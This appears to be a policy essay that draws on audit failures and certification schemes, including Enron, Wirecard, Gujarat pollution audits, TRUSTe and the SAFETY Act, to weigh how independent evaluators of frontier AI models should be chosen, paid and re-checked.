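Andersen had advised Enron on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships before it audited them. The Powers Report (2002), an investigation by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen billed $5.7m for this advice, on top of its regular audit fees. An auditor who rejected the accounting would have been telling Enron that Andersen's own advice was wrong.

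At least one Andersen accountant objected. Carl Bass, a member of the group that ruled on the firm's hardest accounting questions, disagreed with the treatment of the Raptors. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. The previous month, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to one partner's notes, they thought its fees could reach $100m a year.

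In October 2001 Enron cut its reported shareholders' equity by $1.2bn. In November it corrected its reported profits going back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. During this period, staff at Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

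Enron's $25m audit fee would have given its auditor a strong reason to keep the company happy even without the consulting fees that people often blame. Broader evidence on consulting is mixed. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that didn't, and found no significant link between corrections and paying the auditor for internal auditing or for designing financial computer systems. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, while those that bought various unspecified services had more.

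### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing, computer-system design and several other services. The partner leading an audit must now hand it over after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and can fine or ban them.

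The audited company still pays its auditor, and its own directors still choose the firm. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. A company can therefore keep the same firm for decades as long as the partner in charge of the audit changes.

Inspections have the best evidence behind them. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. *The Effect of SOX on Small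 Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) finds that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed.

Rotating partners seems to have done much less. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) uses PCAOB data on American audits and finds no evidence that quality falls over a partner's five years on an audit, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improves it.

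PCAOB inspectors still find many bad audits. The auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The PCAOB mostly selects riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspections also work badly if the firm knows which audits will be inspected. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of planned inspections, then reworked some of its files. The SEC fined it $50m in 2019.

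### Wirecard

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not apply to Wirecard, a German payments company, but the European Union had adopted comparable reforms. A 2014 regulation restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to clients and required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though Germany allowed extensions.

EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade when it refused to sign the 2019 accounts in June 2020. It couldn't confirm the existence of €1.9bn that Wirecard claimed to hold in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

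The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY, Wirecard's auditor, didn't ask a Singapore bank directly about accounts in which Wirecard claimed to hold large sums. Asking the bank is one of the most basic checks in auditing, but EY relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY replied that even a very thorough audit may fail to uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. WorldCom's banks had similarly argued that nobody could have found WorldCom's fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

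The failure was in the audit itself, so a ban on consulting wouldn't have fixed it. EY let its client control the evidence, and an AI evaluator that accepts a developer's own test results without access to the model does roughly the same.

A company that pays for a review doesn't always get a favourable one. After journalists accused Wirecard of fraud, its supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it couldn't verify important transactions. But KPMG had a specific accusation to test and the market was waiting for its findings, whereas most AI evaluations happen before anyone has alleged a problem with the model.

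### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The auditors report to the state pollution regulator as well as to the factory.

The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reconsidered them every two years. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet an audit cost about 24,000 rupees on average, while the tests for a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't doing all the tests.

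Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
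- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of the factories above the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just under the limit, where they put 73% of factories and the engineers found only 19%.

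Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the experiment had just attracted more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, however. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of chimney readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

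Factories in the group with the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

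Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed what factories did when the regulator was likely to act on them, so an honest AI evaluation would probably achieve little if nobody acted on it.

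The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules, though not at those under the new ones. The researchers doubt, however, that the parts would work well alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

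The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also observed the system for only two years, and the engineers doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Competition among vehicle testers

New York State licenses thousands of private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers can choose among them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed.

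This wasn't an experiment, so garages in competitive areas might differ in other ways. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which suggests why competition leads to leniency. Drivers want to pass, and most of the pollution from a dirty exhaust affects other people. The state also restricted what garages could charge, which limited competition on price and gave them more reason to compete on leniency.

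The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted the same "race to the bottom" among certifiers under the first version of SB 813, California's safe-harbour bill. A liability shield would make the problem worse, because a pass would be worth more to a developer, who might have avoided hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, than to a New York driver, who gains only permission to keep driving.

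### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations usually happen because a frontier developer has invited or commissioned them. In either case, the developer sets the terms. It can limit what evaluators see, give them very little time, and restrict what they publish.

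Developers' control over access matters even when they don't pay the evaluator. METR, a non-profit evaluator, said in 2025 that AI companies had given it free access and computing credits but hadn't paid it for its evaluations. Government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute are publicly funded but have generally relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form. An evaluator that charges nothing may therefore still worry that developers will deny it access after a harsh report.

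In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees. This could solve the Wirecard problem if evaluators can inspect original records instead of what the company sends them. But Kalkar and colleagues say disputes over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest, and refuse any payment that depends on the outcome. It also notes that rotating evaluators has a drawback, because each new one has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

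Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture also has a business group, announced in December 2025, that helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may evaluate the models honestly, but it would profit from their success in a way that American rules forbid between financial auditors and their clients. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the logic of Sarbanes-Oxley and bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

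Personal ties create a less obvious conflict. There are few qualified evaluators, and many have worked for frontier developers, know people there, or share the developers' view of which risks matter. Banning evaluators from owning stock in a developer wouldn't remove these ties. Excluding everyone who has them might leave hardly anyone able to do the work.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" at present. Fathom adds that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of independence.

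### Who pays for the campaign for verification?

Some organisations that promote outside evaluation could profit from it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, hoped to become a certifier under the bill. Fathom was therefore asking the state to create a valuable legal benefit that Fathom itself might later award. Opponents said it wasn't clear that any other organisation could meet the requirements. The bill was amended in April 2025 to require the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers, including rules on disclosing their donors and certification income.

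Fathom also helps to fund AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it. AVERI had raised $7.5m by January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer that writes standards an auditor could check, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives. AVERI says it doesn't plan to conduct audits, which removes the most direct conflict of interest.

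Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too. They propose a compulsory fund that would pay evaluators, and two of them, including Chowdhury, work for Humane Intelligence. Legislators should be wary when people who work in evaluation say how large the market ought to be or who should qualify to enter it. But they shouldn't dismiss what Kalkar and colleagues or Fathom say about evaluation because of this interest, since the people who understand a new trade usually work in it.

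### Is it enough to ban payment by results?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require two kinds of review. One is a yearly audit, in which large frontier developers would hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size could depend on the results.

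The largest developers would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department, which would have to issue them within 180 days. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavourable one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would still choose their own IVOs. He argues that an IVO hoping for repeat business will grade leniently, and that a developer comparing IVOs will find a lenient one. He would have insurers assess developers instead, under a compulsory insurance scheme, because insurers would lose money if they underestimated a risk.

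Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds leaves the main incentive in place, because the evaluator still wants to be hired again. Arthur Andersen didn't need a bonus for approving Enron's accounts, since it already expected years of fees from the company. Garages in New York charge for the test whether a car passes or fails, but they still have a reason to be lenient because drivers choose which garage to use.

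Fathom criticises a separate OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors. It prefers government-licensed evaluators, with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. But under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their own evaluator from those with a licence.

### Do licensing and reputation keep evaluators honest?

Supporters of IVOs reply that an evaluator has more to lose than one client. If it approves a dangerous model, the government can take away its licence and other customers will stop trusting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to report dangers, though it may also encourage them to write very long lists of recommendations.

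The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO only if the government is likely enough to discover a bad evaluation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an IVO expects $5m in future profit from one developer, and that a harsh report would make it 40 percentage points more likely to lose that work. An honest harsh report would then cost it $2m on average. If its licence is worth $20m and a dishonest report has a 2% chance of costing it the licence, dishonesty would cost only $0.4m on average. That chance would have to exceed 10% for honesty to be more profitable. Randomly re-checking one report in five, as in Gujarat, would be enough if the re-checks exposed just over half of the dishonest reports they covered.

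Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates, but nearly a third of their readings were false. Licensing didn't deter them because the regulator rarely found out about the false readings. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a new assessment to reproduce the findings of an earlier one, but it doesn't require regular or random re-checks.

Weil doubts that a government could supervise IVOs well, since supporters want private evaluators to make up for governments' lack of expertise. This is a serious problem, but he overstates it. Repeating a sample of tests takes fewer experts than evaluating every model, and the UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models itself. Interpreting disagreements between the original and repeated tests would be harder. Unlike two engineers measuring the same chimney with the same equipment, two competent AI evaluators may get different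 results because they used different prompts or spent different amounts of time. Paying evaluators for matching each other could also encourage them all to use the same safe, familiar tests.

A reputation for accuracy helps an evaluator if the people choosing one want the truth. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors with such a reputation could charge more. Hospitals and banks buying AI models may prefer a strict evaluator, and a developer might hire one to impress them. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers, complaints procedures, peer review and published disciplinary decisions, which would make an evaluator's record easier to judge.

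A developer buying legal protection differs from other customers because a lenient pass protects it as much as a strict one. Weil makes a related point about Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier often cited as proof that reputation works. Its early backers were fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but shoppers want safe products for their own homes. Many of the people a frontier model could hurt, however, never bought it, so they can't punish its developer by switching to another model.

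A common fund that selects and pays evaluators would take that choice away from companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one, and gives Enron as an example of what the fund should prevent. Under the version that Kalkar and colleagues want, companies would have to contribute, and neither they nor the evaluators would help to run the fund. They cite the PCAOB as a model, since companies pay it compulsory fees. But those fees pay for the PCAOB's inspectors, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a better precedent for funding re-checks of evaluations than for assigning evaluators.

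Random assignment would also be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and some would have to withdraw because of their ties to the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, but they would give the evaluator and the developer more time to become friends.

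## Do certificates that carry legal protection stay strict?

Certificates that carry legal protection don't reliably stay strict, judging by two American schemes. In children's online privacy, companies pay private programmes to certify them. The company behind one of these programmes skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews across its privacy seals before the regulator acted. Under the SAFETY Act, which covers anti-terrorism products, a government department does the certifying, so sellers can't shop around for a lenient reviewer. But courts have hardly tested the protection, and there is little evidence about how well the certified products work.

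### Children's online privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and others that knowingly collect their data. Operators must tell parents what they collect and get their consent first. Parents can't sue under the Act, so operators mainly face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. According to Winston & Strawn's *New York AG Concludes Operation Child Tracker*, operators are strictly liable for all tracking on children's pages, however careful they are.

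Under eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, any industry group or other person can ask the FTC to approve a safe harbour programme. The applicant must write guidelines that protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule, explain its business model and testing tools, and have a way to discipline members. It must also review each member at least once a year. The FTC takes public comments, decides within 180 days, and can revoke its approval.

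In return, the FTC treats an operator that follows the programme's guidelines as complying with most of the COPPA rule. When the FTC approved a programme run by the company Aristotle in 2012, it said that members would usually face the programme's own discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation.

On a literal reading, an operator that breaks the guidelines loses this protection, even if it holds a certificate. New York was more generous in 2016, when its attorney general settled with several companies over tracking on children's websites. Viacom paid $500,000, Mattel $250,000 and JumpStart $85,000, according to the National Law Review. Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to a safe harbour programme. Winston & Strawn point out that it had not disclosed some of its tracking, although such programmes rely on full disclosure. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it kept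 its legal protection after failing to tell its evaluator about a dangerous feature.

### TRUSTe's missed reviews

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for companies to display on their websites, and had run an approved children's programme since 2001. It told the public that it re-certified every company each year. The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) that TRUSTe skipped this annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. That count covers all its seals, and the complaint gives no separate figure for the children's seal. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of its reviews.

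In a settlement the FTC announced in November 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000, agreed to report in more detail on its children's programme, and had to keep that programme's records for ten years instead of the usual three. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) lists TRUSTe's fee for a website seal as up to $7,999 a year. Most clients probably paid less than the maximum, and the publicity must have hurt TRUSTe, but a certifier could easily earn more by renewing a seal without a review than it would lose if someone found out.

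New York started investigating TRUSTe in August 2015, five months after the FTC's order became final. The state found that TRUSTe hadn't scanned most or all of the children's pages on some clients' websites for outside trackers, according to findings quoted in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Comment and Request for Investigation*. TRUSTe had also left most or all of the trackers it detected out of some reports to clients, hadn't reasonably determined whether the trackers broke the law, and had failed to finish an annual review of the gaming company Roblox on time. The programme had only 32 customers, according to Hunton. TRUSTe paid another $100,000.

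The state found these problems by looking at websites. IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program* recounts that state investigators had found trackers that broke the rules on the websites of Hasbro and Roblox, both former TRUSTe customers. TRUSTe had been sending the FTC annual reports, but those summarised the programme's own assessments. Re-checking a sample of members' websites, as the Gujarat researchers did with factories, would have been a better test of the certifier.

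The Center for Digital Democracy and another advocacy group asked the FTC to suspend TRUSTe's programme, but the first programme the FTC removed was Aristotle's. In August 2021, two decades after the COPPA rule took effect, the FTC announced that it had taken Aristotle off its list of seven approved programmes. The FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and received an inadequate answer. Staff then said they would recommend revoking Aristotle's approval, and it withdrew. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when the companies that a programme polices also fund it.

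### The 2025 changes

The FTC has since tightened its supervision but left that conflict in place. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires each programme to publish a list of the websites and services it has certified. In its annual report to the FTC, the programme must name members that have left, describe its business model, and include any complaints it received about members breaking its guidelines. The programme must also report every three years on the technology it uses to assess members.

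Annual reviews must now cover data security as well as privacy. Two programmes objected. kidSAFE said a comprehensive security review was beyond the programmes' competence, and the Entertainment Software Rating Board complained that the change would turn them into security auditors. The FTC adopted the requirement anyway, noting that another programme already did some of this work. It declined to set minimum technical standards for the reviews because the tools change too quickly. AI evaluators would more often lack the expertise for part of a review, since an organisation good at testing for dangerous medical advice may know little about cyberattacks.

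One commenter wanted the FTC to publish the programmes' assessments so that parents could compare them. The FTC refused, partly to protect confidential information and partly because it feared that programmes would stop writing down problems if the public could read them. Other commenters complained that programmes might sell consulting to the companies they certify, or that every programme wants more members. The FTC decided that better reporting would be enough and added no conflict-of-interest rules. This seems optimistic, because New York had found TRUSTe's failures while the company was already under special reporting requirements.

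Nobody has shown that membership in a safe harbour programme makes children's data safer. In automated tests of 5,855 children's Android apps, published in 2018, about 5% sent location or contact details without parental consent. Among the 237 apps that safe harbour programmes had certified, the figure was about 10%. TRUSTe had certified only 24 of the 237, but 10 of its 24 sent such data. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 6.6%, not far from the 5% average. Some of the certified apps that sent data may have qualified for exceptions, and certified developers may make more complicated apps that collect more data. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that certification made apps much safer, though they don't prove that it made anything worse.

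### Did certified websites deserve more trust?

Benjamin Edelman had already found something similar for ordinary websites. He checked which of roughly half a million of the most popular sites held a TRUSTe seal in January 2006, then used ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor to compare sites with and without the seal. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

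| Seal | Certified sites rated untrustworthy | Uncertified sites rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A seal is useful to a customer only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites. In Edelman's notation, with s for having a seal and t for being trustworthy, this means

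P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites were still more likely to have the seal when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites with something to hide gain the most from a seal, and they will get one if the certifier doesn't check much. TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The quality of its members also seems to have declined. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

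BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely and required a good record of handling complaints. Its members did better than other sites, but with only three failures the difference could easily be due to chance. The scheme also had a backlog of applications, reported just 631 certificates, and eventually closed to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued to operate.

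TRUSTe rejected the study in a blog post responding to an early version (TRUSTe 2006). The company said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something first. It also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named appeared on its list by mistake, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force, because a site could bombard people with email without breaking TRUSTe's rules, as long as it disclosed the practice. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. But customers who saw the seal probably didn't know how little it covered.

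The website seals in Edelman's comparison carried no legal protection. TRUSTe's children's seal did, but he didn't analyse it separately. His study therefore can't show that a legal shield lowers standards. It suggests that the commercial value of a seal was enough to attract bad applicants, and a shield would give them another reason to apply. A developer that expects to lose $100m in lawsuits would gain more from immunity than one that expects to lose $1m, so if the evaluation is easy to pass, the most dangerous developers have the strongest reason to sign up.

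### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because it worried that companies would keep useful anti-terrorism products off the market for fear of enormous lawsuits. The Act covers services, such as stadium guards, as well as devices, such as bomb detectors. Sellers apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can award three levels of protection, listed in Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015).

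The lowest level, the developmental testing and evaluation designation, is for promising products that still need more evidence. It is temporary, and DHS can end it at any time.

Full designation limits what victims can recover after a terrorist attack. FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services* explains that the seller owes no punitive damages, pays only its own share of damages for losses such as pain and suffering, and can deduct what victims receive from sources such as insurance. The seller must also buy liability insurance in an amount DHS approves. The U.S. Code caps the seller's total liability for an attack at that amount.

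The highest level, certification, adds a rebuttable presumption that the seller has the government contractor defence. This defence normally protects a company that built what the government ordered and warned it of known dangers. A certified seller gets the presumption even if its customer is a private business. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 6, §442*, a victim can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller lied to DHS or committed wilful misconduct when supplying information. A seller that applied honestly but later discovered a fault and ignored it would apparently keep the presumption. The first version of SB 813 had a similar weakness.

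DHS asks for more evidence than a privacy seal required. The U.S. Congress' *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2002) lists earlier government use or "demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness" among its criteria for designation. DHS also evaluates all scientific studies that can feasibly be done on how much the product would reduce harm. Before certifying a product, it reviews the design and decides whether the product will work as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use.

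DHS considers how likely companies are to hold back a product if they don't get legal protection. An equivalent criterion, whether a developer would have had the evaluation anyway, would be especially useful in an AI safe harbour, but most AI proposals leave it out. It is hard to check because every applicant has a reason to say it needs the protection.

### Las Vegas

By December 2015, thirteen years after the Act passed, nobody had tested its protections in court, according to Inside Government Contracts. The best-known attempt to use them followed the shooting of 1 October 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival and killed dozens of people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival site. The festival had hired a security company whose services DHS had certified.

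In July 2018 MGM asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred claims by more than 1,000 victims. MGM hadn't sold the certified service, but it argued that the Act allows suits only against the seller of an approved technology, which would protect everyone else connected with its use. The shooting also had to count as terrorism under the Act, which requires a decision by the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Secretary hadn't made one. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800m, and no court ruled on its argument.

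This leaves the value of the Act's protection uncertain. MGM might have paid more without the Act, so the settlement doesn't show that the Act failed. But the dispute does show that a company may try to use someone else's certificate to protect itself. Under an AI law with similar wording, a business could buy one certified safety tool and claim protection for everything that went wrong around it.

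### Which scheme would an AI safe harbour resemble?

| | Children's privacy | SAFETY Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | Private programmes that the FTC approves | DHS |
| Who pays | The companies under review | Taxpayers fund the review; sellers pay for their own tests and insurance |
| What the certificate affects | Enforcement by the government | Victims' lawsuits after a terrorist attack |
| Re-checks | Every member, at least once a year | A new review when approval expires, usually after five to eight years; sellers must report major changes |
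| How a company loses protection | Breaking the programme's guidelines; the FTC can also remove the whole programme | Misleading DHS, letting the insurance lapse, or changing the product beyond what DHS approved |

Most AI proposals that rely on IVOs resemble the children's scheme, in that a government would approve private certifiers and companies would pay them. TRUSTe's record suggests that the first examination would be more thorough than later ones, because a company wants its certificate quickly and has no reason to complain if the certifier misses a later review. Missed reviews would be worse for AI, because a developer may update its model several times a year, while a children's website may change little. But researchers and journalists test popular chatbots constantly, so they might notice a lax certificate sooner than anyone noticed TRUSTe's missed reviews.

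A scheme modelled on the SAFETY Act would remove the certifier's need to please its customers. It would also leave some money for victims, because sellers have to carry insurance. But it would cap an insured seller's liability at its coverage, so the insurer would have more reason than the seller to worry about hidden faults. A five-year approval would also be nearly useless for an AI model. DHS lets sellers make routine changes without telling it, provided the product still fits the approved description. That may work for a metal detector, but a chatbot could still fit its description after an update had badly weakened its safeguards.

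Neither scheme has produced enough evidence to show whether legal protection makes companies more careful. Finding out for children's privacy would require following the same operators before and after they joined, or comparing them with similar operators that didn't join. Even that would be difficult for the SAFETY Act, because most certified products will never face a terrorist attack, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that they work. A certificate covering an AI model's defences against bioweapons would have the same problem, but one covering a chatbot's advice about medication would be much easier to check, since people ask for such advice every day.

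## Do companies that earn legal credit for their own safety programmes cause less harm?

Some do, but the scheme with the best results gives companies the least protection. American industrial plants that reported their own environmental violations in return for smaller government fines later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. People injured by the plants could still sue under the fines policy. American employers can use a complaints procedure to help defeat some harassment suits, and nearly all of them have one, but the share of women in management often fell after they introduced it. These schemes reward what a company does itself, without certification by an outside body.

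### Workplace harassment

In two 1998 cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the US Supreme Court gave employers an affirmative defence to some harassment claims. The defence applies when a supervisor harassed an employee but didn't fire, demote or formally penalise her. The employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or another safeguard.

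The Court didn't intend to reward a policy that existed only on paper. It refused to let Boca Raton use the defence, as the city had a harassment policy but had never given it to its beach lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher.

Other judges have often looked less closely. In *When organizations rule*, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman (not the Edelman who studied website seals), Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which a judge treated the mere presence of a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy as a sign that the employer hadn't discriminated. Judges did this more often over time, especially when ruling on something they couldn't observe directly.

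In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on their anti-discrimination procedures without examining them. This doesn't prove that the judges' reasoning changed the results, since some of those employers probably had good procedures and deserved to win. The sample also leaves out the many disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

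Nearly all of these opinions came before the 1998 defence, so judges were giving employers credit that no rule required. Judges could do the same under California's SB 813, which makes an AI audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. A judge who can't tell whether a developer's safeguards work may treat the existence of an audit as proof that they work.

The procedures themselves have a poor record. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) studied 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Harassment is hard to count because a good programme may lead more victims to report it, so they measured the share of women in management instead, reasoning that harassment makes women leave their jobs. They estimated how that share changed within each workplace after it introduced a programme, controlling for its other personnel policies and for trends in its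 state and industry.

Complaints procedures did the most damage in workplaces where women held the fewest management jobs (less than 6.7%). There, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management all fell after the employer introduced a procedure. In the workplaces with the most women managers, only Hispanic women's share rose. Training for all employees, which usually lists forbidden behaviour, did no better, and white women's share of management fell after employers introduced it.

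Training for managers worked much better. It teaches them to notice signs of harassment and step in, which treats them as the victim's allies instead of as suspects. White women in management increased by an estimated 16% in the workplaces that had started with the fewest women managers. In the workplaces that had started with the most, each of the three minority groups in management increased by 14% to 16%.

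Complaints procedures may backfire because complaining is risky. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of federal workers in which 66% of the women who had complained said they faced retaliation. Other research finds that employers rarely move or dismiss the harasser. But an employee who stays silent may give her employer the second half of its defence, and courts have often refused to accept a general fear of retaliation as a reason for not complaining.

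This evidence has serious limits. Women leave management for many reasons besides harassment, and an employer may introduce a programme just after a scandal that would have driven women out anyway. The data also cover only four years after the Supreme Court's decisions. By 1998, 95% of companies already had complaints procedures, so the study measures the effect of the programmes that the Court chose to reward, not the effect of the reward itself.

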